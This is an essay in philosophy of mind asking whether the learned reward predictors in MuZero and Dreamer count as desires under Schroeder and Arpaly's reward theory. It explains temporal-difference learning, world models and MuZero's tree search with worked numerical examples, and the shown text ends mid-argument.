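# Learned reward predictors in MuZero and Dreamer as internal reward

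## Reward, learned world models and the reward theory of desire

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, programs learn how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score. Some of these programs also learn a simulator of the world they act in. Two of the best known are MuZero, which DeepMind first applied to board games and Atari video games, and Dreamer, which its developers first applied to simulated bodies steered from camera images. In both, one part of the simulator learns to predict the score.

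The reward theory of desire is based on research into how brains do reinforcement learning, the kind of learning MuZero and Dreamer use. Timothy Schroeder proposed the theory in 2004 and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their view, to want something is to have a mind that treats it as a reward, in a technical sense taken from the study of learning. If that is right, it makes sense to ask whether a program that predicts its own reward thereby has anything that counts as wanting under the theory.

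### How reinforcement learning works

In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) distinguish an agent, which learns and makes choices, from its environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. At each time step the agent is in some state (informally, whatever information it has about the environment) and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a single number, the reward signal. In a video game, the state might be the picture on the screen, the action a joystick movement, and the reward signal the points scored since the last step. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to collect more reward over the long run.

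"The long run" has an exact meaning here. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at step t, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in his overview *Reinforcement Learning*, works an example with γ = 0.99. An agent that reaches a final reward of 1 in 15 steps gets a return of 0.86, while one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84, so discounting favours the quicker route. With γ = 0 the agent would care about nothing beyond the next reward, and with γ = 1 a distant reward counts as much as a near one.

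An agent has to estimate its return, since the return depends on what happens later. The value function estimates, for each state, the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. Reward and value often differ. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, gives the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding, but grinding the beans almost certainly is not. Grinding still has a high value because it is a necessary step towards drinking the coffee. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, since without rewards there would be nothing for values to estimate. However, agents choose by value, so most of the algorithms in their book are methods for estimating it.

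One way to improve an estimate is to wait for the outcome and compare. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. Haas explains it with a weather forecast: if on Monday the forecast for Saturday is a 90% chance of rain, and on Tuesday it is 60%, one can already lower Monday's figure, without waiting for Saturday. The later estimate corrects the earlier one. For an agent that passes from state s to state s′ and receives reward r on the way, the temporal-difference error is

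δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the value function. The first two terms are what the agent now has reason to expect, given the reward it has just received and the state it has reached. The last term is what it expected a step ago. The algorithm then moves V(s) some fraction of the way towards the new figure.

Suppose a rat hears a sound and a moment later gets a piece of cheese worth 1. Let γ = 1, and let the value of the state after the cheese be 0. At the start V(sound) = 0, so when the cheese arrives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and this positive error raises V(sound). If each update adds a tenth of the error, V(sound) is 0.1 after one pairing and 0.19 after two, and it continues towards 1. Once V(sound) = 1, the cheese brings δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The cheese is still worth 1, but V(sound) no longer changes. If the cheese then fails to come, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and V(sound) drops. An error can also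 occur before any reward arrives. If V(sound) = 1 and nothing announces the sound, so that the silence before it has a value near 0, the step from silence to sound produces δ ≈ 0 + 1 − 0 = 1.

The example uses a rat because the reward theory of desire depends on a finding about mammalian brains. In the mid-1990s, as Haas recounts, neuroscientists found that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows the temporal-difference algorithm. The neurons respond when things turn out better or worse than expected.

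### Learning with a model and without one

The rat in the example attaches numbers to situations without representing what leads to what. This kind of learning is model-free, and Haas links it to habit, as when an animal presses a button because doing so in similar circumstances has brought reward. Model-based learning adds a world model, a simulator that takes a state and an action and predicts what follows. An agent with a world model can plan by working through possible futures before it acts, as a chess player considers a move, the likely reply and the move after that.

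A simulator that predicts only the next state is not enough for planning. Suppose a program simulates two routes through a maze. The environment has sent no reward signal for either route because the program has not moved, so the program must score each route itself to choose between them. A value function can score the state where the simulation stops, but a route's score also depends on the rewards and penalties along the way.

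In some tasks, a program can score certain outcomes from the rules alone. Sutton and Barto describe a tic-tac-toe player that, before playing any games, assigns 1 to every board with three of its own marks in a row and 0 to every board it can no longer win. Similarly, a chess programmer can build in a test for checkmate. But a program that faces an unfamiliar video game with access to only the screen and the points has no such test. It can instead train a reward predictor on a record of which reward signals followed which states and actions. The predictor outputs a number for a step, and the training procedure compares that number with the reward signal that arrived and adjusts the predictor to shrink the gap. The trained predictor can score imagined steps as well as real ones, and its output is called the predicted reward. MuZero uses predicted rewards while it searches through possible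 moves, and Dreamer uses them to train its policy on simulated experience.

The error that trains a reward predictor is different from the temporal-difference error, δ. If the predictor outputs 0.2 for a step that brought a reward of 1, the error is 0.8, and training pushes the output upward. This corrects a forecast of the reward for one step, whereas δ corrects an estimate of all future reward. In many algorithms, δ also changes the policy by making an action more probable if it led to a positive δ.

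In Murphy's formal definition, the environment sends the reward signal, but in his opening diagram the agent computes its rewards internally by comparing its state with a goal. The difference matters little to engineers, because the researcher designs the reward signal to communicate what the program should achieve and can supply it from whichever side is convenient. The source of reward is harder to identify in animals. Haas cites the psychologists Juechems and Summerfield, who point out that nothing in nature gives an animal an explicit reward signal. The taste of an apple is a sensory observation like any other, and the animal's own brain has to assign it a reward value. According to the reward theory, the place to look for desire is whatever in the animal assigns that value.

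### Three accounts of desire

Someone who desires tea will usually make some, enjoy the thought of having it, and keep thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) sorts theories of desire largely by which of these effects they treat as essential to desire.

The action account of desire is the most widely held. In its more careful form, to desire a state of affairs P, such as drinking tea, is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring P about. On the pleasure account, to desire P is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that P, and displeasure in its seeming that not-P. On the reward account, action and pleasure are normal effects of desire, and the desire itself is something that drives learning. Arpaly and Schroeder write that to desire P intrinsically is "to constitute P as a reward".

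The key word in that formula is "constitute". For Arpaly and Schroeder, a reward is whatever triggers a specific sort of learning, as when a pupil comes to speak more in class because speaking has gone well. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes the mechanism they have in mind. The brain's reward system compares the reward it is receiving now with the reward it had expected by now. The difference is the learning signal, which is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. (This signal is δ when no further reward is in prospect, so that the middle term is zero.) A positive signal makes the behaviour that came before it more likely in future. To constitute P as a reward is to be organised so that representing P as the case contributes to such a signal. Something is a reward in this sense only if some creature's reward system responds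 to it in this way, and the creature need not have worked for it or earned it.

Their illustration is Juan, an inexperienced dancer. His partner steps towards him, he steps back in time, and she smiles. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to match her step next time. According to the theory, he also wanted her to smile, in some sense. Aversion works the same way, with punishment in place of reward.

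### Why not the action account?

The best-known case against the action account is Warren Quinn's Radioman, from 1993. Radioman is in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees to be off. He does not do this to hear music, news or anything else; he simply has the disposition. In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss add a detail that shows his actions are not mere reflexes. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios in it, and stay out if he believes that someone has wired them to explosives. Even the careful version of the action account therefore implies that he desires to turn on radios, but to most people who consider the case, it seems that he does not. Quinn thought that the state might explain why he turns on a particular radio but could not make the act sensible.

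The reward theory avoids wrongly attributing to Radioman a desire to turn on radios. On this theory, he would have that desire only if a radio's being on contributed to a learning signal in him, and nothing in his description suggests that it does. Still, the case supports the theory less than it may seem to. Pober raises the possibility of a modified Radioman whose reward system produces the right signal when a radio comes on, but who is otherwise the same. The theory implies that this man desires to turn on radios, yet it is far from clear that he seems any less odd than the original. Smithies and Weiss agree that Radioman lacks the desire, but their reason is that he has no disposition to feel attracted to turning radios on. So if one accepts that he lacks the desire, the case counts against the action account, but it does not favour an account based on learning over one based on feeling.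 Pineda-Oliva, in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, argues that the action account survives the case.

He also answers an objection from Schroeder's earlier book. The objection is that intentions and habits also move people to act, so a theory that defines desire by its power to produce action cannot distinguish desires from them. The theory also has trouble explaining why people seem to want things that no action of theirs could serve, such as for a committee to decide in their favour whatever they do, or never to have been born. A defender of the theory may reply that these are mere wishes.

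Arpaly and Schroeder give most weight to a more general argument about method, using a method Pober calls natural kindism. One starts with the job people associate with desire, which is to cause certain kinds of actions, feelings and thoughts, then looks for whatever in the brain does that job and identifies desire with it. Chemists did something similar when they identified water with H₂O. Arpaly and Schroeder find that all these effects originate in the dopamine-releasing reward system, and conclude that desires are states of that system.

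The method does not by itself lead to an account based on learning. Carolyn Morillo applied it to the same system in 1990 and concluded that the system's activity is pleasure. Schroeder holds that the activity causes pleasure but is distinct from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that some drugs produce pleasure without working through the reward system, and that rats deprived of the system can still enjoy tastes. Both findings favour Schroeder's view over Morillo's, but they leave open how much of the rest of his theory to accept.

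A reviewer of Schroeder's 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepted much of his picture of the reward system as a first approximation but objected to a step in his reasoning. In ordinary speech a reward is something a person has deserved or worked for, while in experimental psychology it is whatever reinforces behaviour. Schroeder draws conclusions about desire from reward in the psychologists' sense, using the everyday idea that a reward is something one wants. This works only if the two senses refer to the same thing. The objection is fair, and it is a useful warning because computer scientists use "reward" in a third sense, for a number that the environment delivers.

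The reward theory of desire implies that a creature unable by its nature to move or feel might still have desires, as long as it represents and learns in the right way. It could want sunny days without enjoying them and without any urge to do anything about the weather. Many readers find this hard to accept, and critics count it against the theory. It also makes the theory worth trying on a computer program, because one can leave aside whether the program feels anything.

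### Intrinsic and instrumental, standing and occurrent

Arpaly and Schroeder's theory covers only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something at least partly for its own sake. A merely instrumental desire is for something only as a means. Someone who wants to catch the bus to get to work has an instrumental desire, and no learning signal has to respond to the bus as such. Arpaly and Schroeder also describe realizer desires, which are neither intrinsic nor instrumental. Juan's desire for his partner to smile may be one, because he wants her approval for its own sake and her smile is what that approval amounts to at that moment.

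In the 2004 book's version of the theory, even the desire for food is instrumental, because it serves unconscious intrinsic desires to keep the body's blood sugar, salt and so on near certain levels. The Notre Dame reviewer objects that a hungry child who reaches for a roll surely wants something more than that for its own sake.

The theory is also about standing desires, which people have even while asleep or under anaesthetic. Ben may want a new pair of skates for three months, and for most of that time the desire does nothing. When it makes him stop at a shop window, it is occurrent, meaning that it plays some role in his mind just then. Schroeder therefore identifies a desire with the lasting organisation that would contribute to the learning signal if the right representation occurred. Neither he nor Arpaly identifies it with the signal itself, which is over in a moment. Pober compares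 this arrangement to a light bulb with a switch. Representing the desired thing throws the switch, the learning signal is the light, and the desire is the bulb, which is there whether or not it is lit.

A reward predictor looks like a promising candidate for a desire. It is inside the agent, and it takes in a representation of a situation and outputs a number called reward. The trained network also persists when the program is idle, much as Ben's desire for skates persists when he is asleep. But predicting that something will bring reward does not obviously make it a reward, so the predictor may not be the state that Arpaly and Schroeder's theory requires. It may only forecast a reward that something else constitutes. Arpaly and Schroeder were writing about brains, some years before either MuZero or Dreamer existed, and did not consider such a case.

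## Constituting a reward and predicting one

The reward theory of desire depends on a difference between states of an animal's reward system that settle what counts as a reward for that animal and states that predict how much reward is coming. Similarly, a commentator at a skating competition may predict every score correctly, but the judges' marks determine the score. A program's reward predictor seems to be like the commentator, since engineers train it to match a number that comes from elsewhere. Whether it could also settle what counts as a reward for the program depends on what exactly the theory requires.

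### Four requirements

Schroeder gave exact definitions in his 2004 book, *Three Faces of Desire*. Vlaovic (2006), in *Utility Comparisons Naturalized*, a master's thesis that Schroeder supervised, quotes them at length. In them Schroeder ties an intrinsic desire that P to the capacity to perceive or think that P, and he relies on computational theories of reinforcement learning to say exactly what counts as a learning signal. (He often calls this signal a "reward signal", but it arises inside the learner and is not the number that an environment delivers to a program.)

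One can separate four requirements on a state that constitutes P as a reward:

1. Representation: the state takes a representation of P as input.
2. Learning: its output contributes to a learning signal that changes behaviour.
3. Authority: it fixes how rewarding P is, and so cannot be mistaken about that.
4. Independence: its contribution does not depend on P's continuing association with something else.

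Schroeder states the representation and learning requirements outright. Pober derives authority as a consequence of the theory. Independence comes from the summary of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. According to that summary, the representations that make up intrinsic desires can keep producing the signal even if they are no longer associated with representations of other things. The wording is the reviewer's, but it fits the theory, which covers only things people want for their own sake.

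The representation requirement is easy to meet. For Schroeder, a representation is anything with content that forms part of a perception or thought and can pass output to the reward system. He also writes that nothing in learning theory rules out "very different, even inorganic, units playing the roles that neurons play in us", so running on silicon does not by itself disqualify a program.

Predictions also affect the learning signal, which complicates the learning requirement. In Vlaovic's example, Khan wants the United States to abolish the death penalty, and wants this for its own sake. Before any news arrives, her brain predicts how much reward, x, to expect concerning the death penalty. She then learns that a bill against it has passed, and another part of her brain classifies the news as rewarding to degree y. Her brain computes z = y − x and sends z as a dopamine signal, which changes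 the connections between neurons. If x = 0.3 and y = 1, then z = 0.7.

Khan's desire makes the news produce a high y. But if she had been more confident that the bill would pass, so that x = 0.9, the signal would have been only 0.1. Her prediction therefore also influences the signal, by lowering it. The contribution that matters must be to y, the reward received, because if any influence on the signal were enough to meet the learning requirement, expecting abolition would help to make it a punishment, which is absurd. Arpaly and Schroeder place desires at y, whereas the output of a reward predictor fits most naturally at x.

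The requirement also concerns learning, not dopamine as such. The Notre Dame reviewer points out that dopamine neurons respond to novelty and uncertainty as well as to reward, and that 14 per cent of those in the midbrain fire in response to unpleasant stimuli such as pain, at least when the animal seems to have some chance of controlling them. If firing were enough for desire, some animals would want to be in pain. Schroeder's definition avoids this because it identifies the signal by the kind of learning it causes.

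He also holds that an aversion to something is not the same as a desire for its opposite. In Vlaovic's example, one voter wants a Republican candidate to lose and another is averse to having a Republican in office. If the Republican wins, the first feels disappointed and the second anxious. A program that receives its reward as a single number has no obvious counterpart to this difference, since a reward of −1 could stand for either.

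It is less clear that the learning has to change behaviour. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, argues that it does not, using Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers. These are imaginary creatures that cannot move but have strong feelings about the weather, such as hope on a sunny day and despair on a cloudy one. Tan holds that they constitute sunshine as a reward, although they cannot act and so have no disposition to act that could grow stronger. But the example does not establish this, because the story gives the Weather Watchers feelings but no learning signal, and the reward theory requires the signal.

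Tan and Vlaovic both cite a better case, an experiment on rats by Bao, Chan and Merzenich (2001). The experimenters played the rats a tone and then stimulated their dopamine neurons. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised to detect that frequency better, but this did not happen when the experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors there. The rats had learned to hear something better, which is not in itself a change in behaviour. So the learning Schroeder has in mind is somewhat broader than learning behaviour, although in a program that plays games, behaviour is the natural place to look for it.

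The judges have an authority that the commentator lacks. Suppose that Juan, the inexperienced dancer, sees his partner smile and his brain registers a reward of 0.6. According to the theory, the 0.6 cannot be wrong about how rewarding the smile was for him. As Pober puts it, received reward cannot misrepresent how much reward an organism is getting, because it constitutes that amount. Juan can still be wrong about the smile, which may have been a wince. In that case his brain learns from a false representation of what his partner did, but it is not mistaken about whether her smiling would be a reward.

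Not everyone accepts that reward signals can't be wrong. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx proposes that biological reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate. The mind would then use reward signals to estimate value roughly as it uses signals from the retina to estimate distance, and presumably reward signals could mislead us in the same way. If he is right, an animal's own reward signals also provide evidence about something beyond themselves, and the contrast between constituting a reward and predicting one is less sharp than the reward theory needs it to be.

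The independence requirement excludes things that matter to a creature only as signs or means. When a rat has learned to associate a sound with cheese, the sound sets off a positive learning signal of its own. An observer who recorded only the burst of dopamine could not tell whether a reward or a cue for one had caused it. Breaking the association would help to distinguish them. If the cheese stops coming and the sound gradually loses its effect, the sound was only a sign. But some signs may keep their effect, and Pober notes, citing Peter Railton, that a creature can come to desire intrinsically a stimulus that began as a cue. The corresponding test for a reward predictor is to stop the real reward and see whether the predictor's output continues to shape behaviour.

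### The pure forecaster

Suppose one program monitors another as it plays a video game. The first program receives the player's screen images and joystick movements, and before each step it correctly predicts how many points the player will receive. But nobody reads these predictions, the player has no access to them, and the first program takes no actions of its own.

The forecaster takes a representation of the game situation as input, so it meets the representation requirement if any program does. It fails the learning requirement because its outputs don't make anyone's actions more or less likely. It also lacks authority. If it had output 5 for a step that brought 10 points, the player would still have received 10 and the forecaster would have been wrong. It never makes such an error, but accurate forecasting is not one of the requirements. On the reward theory, therefore, it has no desire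 for points.

Training a forecaster changes the connections in its network, much as dopamine changed the rats' hearing, but the error that trains a forecaster is of a different kind from the error that trains behaviour. Suppose that early in training the forecaster outputs 2 for a step that brings 10 points, and 10 for a step that brings 2. It is off by 8 both times, so if the training procedure penalises the square of the error, as many do, the penalty is 64 both times. Training will raise the first output and lower the second, but it does not favour steps that bring 10 points over steps that bring 2. A forecaster assigned to a player who never scores could reduce its error to zero and keep it there.

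Suppose a player learns from the difference between the points it received and the points it expected. If it expected 2 and received 10, the error is +8, and the move it made becomes more likely. If it expected 10 and received 2, the error is −8, and the move becomes less likely. The sign of the error determines whether the player learns to repeat or avoid a move, a role it did not have for the forecaster. Tan similarly describes the learning that Schroeder's theory requires as leaving a system better able to obtain whatever positively reinforced it and to avoid whatever negatively reinforced it. Training the forecaster improves its ability to anticipate points but not its ability to obtain them.

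The forecaster, at least as described, does not constitute accuracy as a reward, even though training pushes it towards accuracy. The training procedure computes the error outside the forecaster, and the forecaster never has to represent how accurate it is. It therefore fails the representation requirement with respect to accuracy.

Suppose an engineer disconnects the game's points from the player's learning and uses the forecaster's output instead. The forecaster's network is unchanged, but the player now makes more of the moves that lead to high forecasts. If the forecaster outputs 5 for a step that brings no points, the player learns as it would have from 5 real points. The 5 is wrong as a forecast of points, but it is hard to see what it could be wrong about when it is the reward the player learns from.

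So to tell whether a network constitutes something as a reward, one has to know what the program does with the network's output, as well as what the network computes and how engineers trained it. The same network can merely predict reward in one program and be a serious candidate for a desire in another. Even in the second program it would be only a candidate, because it learned its outputs from the game's points and might not pass the test of independence.

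### The argument from truth and falsity

Arpaly and Schroeder have an argument that would rule out even this candidate. In *In Praise of Desire* they consider whether desires might belong to the part of the reward system that predicts reward, and they conclude that this is impossible. Pober quotes their reasoning, which concerns brains. For a reward predictor it would run as follows:

1. The output of a reward predictor is true or false, since it makes a claim about how much reward a step will bring.
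2. Desires are neither true nor false.
3. So the output of a reward predictor is not a desire.

If this argument is sound, it does not matter where the predictor's output goes.

The first premise needs a slight change, from truth to accuracy, because a reward predictor outputs numbers. Suppose a step gives a reward of 1 70% of the time and 0 otherwise. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is 0.7, which never equals the reward received. But 0.7 matches the average reward, whereas 0.4 would not, so replacing truth with accuracy doesn't weaken the argument.

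If a network's outputs are claims about the world, the network is more like a store of beliefs than like a desire. Another objection to this argument is that it compares a standing state, which is what Arpaly and Schroeder take a desire to be, with a momentary output, which is what can be accurate or inaccurate. The standing state in a program is the trained network, and it seems odd to call a network true. But a sleeping person's belief that Paris is in France is also a standing state, and it is true, so the objection gives little support to treating the predictor as a desire.

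Common sense supports the second premise. Someone who wants snow tomorrow and wakes up to rain is disappointed but hasn't made a mistake. But some theories of desire imply that the premise is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, perhaps held by Socrates, on which to desire something is to believe that it is good, so a desire for something worthless would be a false belief. David Lewis argued that a version of this view leads to contradictions within standard decision theory, because rational people revise their beliefs and their desires in different ways. Several philosophers have replied with other formulations. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold instead that to desire something is for it to appear good, and appearances can mislead, as when a stranger looks like Mikhail Gorbachev. Rats are a difficulty for all these theories, because they seem to want to get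 away from cats but do not seem to represent anything as good.

Carruthers gives a further reason for doubt in *On Valence*. Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant aspect of mental states, which many researchers think makes a desire feel good or bad. On one theory, valence is a kind of command, "more of this!" or "less of this!", and commands are neither true nor false. Carruthers argues for the rival theory that valence represents how good or bad something is for the creature in evolutionary terms, which means it could be wrong.

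These theories show that Arpaly and Schroeder need a reason for their second premise, but they don't establish that a reward predictor has desires, since a forecast of points is not obviously a belief, or an appearance, that anything is good.

### Direction of fit

Their reason, as Pober reconstructs it, is an idea about how beliefs and desires relate to the world, which philosophers call direction of fit. In the usual illustration, from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops with a list that includes butter, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine instead, the mistake is in what he did, and he cannot correct it by crossing out "butter" on his list. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record. Many philosophers have taken beliefs to be like the record, which ought to match the world, and desires to be like the shopping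 list, which the world ought to match. A prediction of reward is like the record, so if a mental state can fit the world in only one of these ways, a prediction cannot be a desire.

Pober replies that the idea conflates two things that Bence Nanay distinguished in a 2023 book. One is the relation between a representation and what it represents, which Nanay calls intrinsic direction of fit. The other is how someone uses the representation, or what role it plays, which he calls extrinsic direction of fit. In Pober's example, someone can believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, want it to be, or both. The content is the same in each case, and it is true if the sun shines. If the morning turns out to be overcast, the person should give up the belief but has no such reason to give up the desire. The desire would have been a reason to use a weather machine if the person had one, and without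 one it is a reason to be sad.

Nanay holds that every representation is descriptive in the intrinsic sense. Pober needs this to be true only of the representations involved in beliefs and desires. Schroeder's own account supports this narrower claim, since it holds that desires get their content from the same capacities for perception and thought as beliefs do. If so, a desire can have the content of a prediction, as long as the person who has it doesn't treat it the way they would treat a belief. This allows for Pober's theory that desires are a kind of expectation.

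Pober also refers to doubts about the whole idea of direction of fit. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, calls the idea "hopeless" and argues that the two directions are not the mirror images they are supposed to be. A belief fairly clearly ought to match the world, but it is much less clear in what sense the world ought to match a desire, when the desire may be to murder someone out of curiosity. Even Mark Platts, whose account is one of the best known, added the qualifier "crudely" when he wrote that the world should change to fit our desires, and John Searle treated direction of fit as a primitive notion that he could not analyse further. Others think the idea is worth repairing. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) criticises two earlier analyses and defends a new one in terms of norms.

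Frost's doubts about direction of fit help Pober less than one might expect. They remove one reason for saying that desires are neither true nor false, but people can say this without any theory of direction of fit, because nobody calls a wish for snow false when it rains. Frost also keeps beliefs and desires far apart. According to Frost, a standard of truth is part of what makes something a belief, and desires have no matching standard. The practical counterpart of a belief is a kind of event, such as the man's shopping, which can go wrong as a performance. A forecast of reward is held to a standard of accuracy, which on Frost's view would be a reason to class it with beliefs.

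Nanay's distinction helps Pober more. It shows that a state can have true or false content without being a belief, so a reward predictor's predictions do not prove that it has no desires. But the distinction classifies states by how they are used, and a reward predictor is used just like a belief in one respect. When its forecast and the reward disagree, the training procedure changes the forecast, as Pober thinks one should change the belief about Boston when the clouds arrive.

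The fact that a program uses its predictions to choose actions does not show that they constitute a reward, since people also use beliefs to choose actions. Someone may go to a café because they believe it is open. People try to make the world match their desires, but a program that plans with predicted rewards does not try to make its predictions come true. If it predicts a reward of −10 for walking into lava, it looks for a different route.

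A better reply would be that one state can have both uses. Frost mentions that David Velleman thinks full-blooded intentional action depends on attitudes that fit the world in both directions. A program could correct a number against the rewards that arrive and also use it to strengthen some dispositions to act and weaken others. The corrections alone would not then disqualify the number from being part of a desire. But one would have to show that a particular program uses its predictions in the second way, and Pober's reply to Arpaly and Schroeder does not show this for any program. Pober's reply applies equally to the pure forecaster, whose outputs have the kind of content that Pober allows a desire to have. The forecaster still wants nothing, because its outputs have no effects.

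## MuZero: predicted reward inside a search

Unlike the pure forecaster, MuZero's reward predictor affects what an agent does. The program adds up predicted rewards whenever it chooses a move, and later trains its policy on the results. The details of the algorithm determine whether this is the kind of effect the reward theory requires.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) presented MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero, which planned with the actual rules of the game. MuZero is not given the rules, so it has to learn a world model to plan with. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a record at the time across 57 Atari games. The reward predictor matters most in the Atari games, where points can arrive at any step.

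### A world model in three parts

MuZero's world model consists of three functions, all of them neural networks. The representation function takes recent observations and outputs a latent state. In Atari, the observations are the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions. The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function takes a latent state and outputs a policy and a value. In symbols:

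s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)

The predicted reward is one of the two outputs of g. MuZero applies h once, to what has been on the screen, and can then apply g repeatedly to follow a sequence of actions it has not taken. Training does not require a latent state to contain enough information to redraw the screen, so it is hard to say whether latent states represent anything.

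Schrittwieser and colleagues write that a planning algorithm can work on the "internal rewards" that the dynamics function produces, which they distinguish from the "true, observed reward". "Internal" describes where the reward is computed, and they make no claim about whether the system wants anything. The phrase is still apt in one way, because the learned model has the form of a complete task, with its own states, actions and rewards, for the search to solve. During a search there is no other reward to compare the predicted reward with, so a mismatch with the observed reward can show up only in training.

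For training, the program stores the games it has played. It picks a moment from a stored game and gives the representation function the observations up to that moment. The dynamics function then runs K = 5 steps ahead, using the actions the agent really took but none of the later screens. The training procedure adjusts all three functions together to reduce a single total:

loss = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ)] + c‖θ‖²

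Here ℓʳ measures the gap between the reward signal u received at a step and the predicted reward r. The next two terms compare the value v and the policy p with their targets, z and π, which come wholly or partly from the search. The last term discourages large weights in the networks. The reward term is the same kind of error that trained the pure forecaster.

Even perfect training would not make the predicted reward equal the average reward. Atari games vary widely in how many points they award, so the researchers compress rewards with a function close to a square root, train the network on the compressed scale, and undo the compression afterwards. If a step is equally likely to bring 0 or 3 points, the average is 1.5, but the search would plan with a prediction of about 1.25 even if the network were perfectly trained, because the averaging happens on the compressed scale.

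### How the search works

Before each move, the program builds a tree of possible futures. The root is the latent state for the current situation, each branch is an action, and each later node is the latent state that the dynamics function outputs for the action leading to it. In Atari, the program runs 50 simulations to build the tree. Each simulation starts at the root and follows branches until it reaches an action the search has not yet tried from that node. The program then applies the dynamics function once to get a predicted reward and a new latent state, and the prediction function once to get a value for the new state.

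It then passes the result back up the path. For a path of l steps, the total at the root is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡv

where the r's are the predicted rewards along the path and v is the leaf value, the value of the state where the path stops. G is an estimate of the return. It uses predicted rewards for the steps that the search has imagined, and the value function for everything after them. For each branch the program stores N, the number of simulations that have gone through it, and Q, the mean of their totals. If one simulation through a branch gives 2.8 and the next gives 3.2, Q is 3.0.

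On the way down the tree, the program picks the action with the highest score on this rule:

Q + cP√(ΣN) / (1 + N)

P is the probability that the policy gives to the action, ΣN is the total number of visits to all actions at that node, and c is about 1.25. The program first rescales Q so that the lowest value in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. The second part of the score is large for actions with a high P and few visits. As an action gets more visits, this part shrinks and Q matters more.

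After the simulations finish, the agent samples its move with probabilities that depend on the visit counts at the root. Early in training, these probabilities are proportional to the visit counts. Later, the program sharpens them so that the agent chooses the most visited action more often.

### An example with two moves

An agent with discount γ = 0.9 can go left or right, and its search looks one step ahead. For left, the predicted reward is 1 and the leaf value is 2, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. For right, the predicted reward is 0 and the leaf value is 4, for a total of 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If the policy initially gives each action probability 0.5 and every simulation returns the same totals, then under the selection rule 46 of 50 simulations go right and 4 go left. Early in training, the agent chooses actions in proportion to these counts, so it goes right with probability 0.92.

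If the predicted reward for left changes to 2 and everything else stays the same, the total for left is 2 + 1.8 = 3.8. This is more than 3.6, so left gets the 46 visits and the agent goes left with probability 0.92. The game itself hasn't changed, and going left still brings as many points as before.

The search needs predicted rewards to rank plans correctly, even though they usually make up a small part of a plan's total in a real Atari game. The discount factor there is 0.997, so a game that brings 0.1 points a step without end has a return of about 33, and the next five steps supply only about 0.5 points of that. The effect of leaving out predicted rewards is clear in a maze where a pellet is worth 10 points, the rest of the maze is worth 50 once the pellet is eaten, and γ = 0.99. Eating the pellet totals 10 + 0.99 × 50 = 59.5. Waiting one step leaves the agent in a state that is still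 worth 59.5, for a total of 0.99 × 59.5 = 58.9, so the search favours eating. Without the predicted reward, eating would total 49.5 and waiting 58.9, so the search would favour waiting.

### Where each kind of reward enters learning

So far, the predicted reward has only influenced a choice, which a belief can also do. The reward theory is about learning, and MuZero learns from three targets.

The target for the reward predictor is the reward signal. The target for the value function is a mixture:

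z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

The u's are the reward signals from the next n steps of the stored game, with n = 10 in Atari. The last term, ν, is the search value, the average total that the search found from the state n steps later, including predicted rewards. In the example, ν is about 3.54 when the predicted reward for left is 1 and about 3.78 when it is 2, so a change in the predictor also changes the value target for an earlier state. If search paths are about five steps long, a value target contains ten real rewards, about five predicted ones, and a leaf value learned from earlier targets of the same kind. Roughly a third of the rewards that the value function adds up would then be predicted.

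The policy's training target is the share of visits that each action received in the search. In the example, training moves the policy from 0.5 for each action towards 0.08 for left and 0.92 for right, or the reverse once the predicted reward for left has gone up. The target does not include the reward signal, so the points that the agent receives affect its policy only by correcting the reward predictor and the value function, whose outputs the search adds together.

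| What the program trains | Reward signal in its target | Predicted reward in its target |
|---|---|---|
| Reward predictor | Yes | No |
| Value function | Yes, for the first n steps | Yes, through the search value |
| Policy | No | Yes, through the visit counts |

A variant called MuZero Reanalyze reruns the search on stored games with newer networks. Its value target ends in an output of the value function instead of a search value, so predicted rewards no longer enter that target directly, though they still affect the policy target.

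### Is this the learning that the theory requires?

Schrittwieser and colleagues do not discuss desire, so we have to apply the reward theory's own definitions to MuZero. The learning requirement is that a state contribute to the learning signal as received reward, as Khan's desire did, and not as expected reward, as her prediction did. MuZero's predicted reward has the effect of received reward, since the higher it is for going left, the more training strengthens the disposition to go left. It also takes the place of received reward in the arithmetic. A one-step search computes r + γv, which matches the first two terms of the temporal-difference error except that r is predicted.

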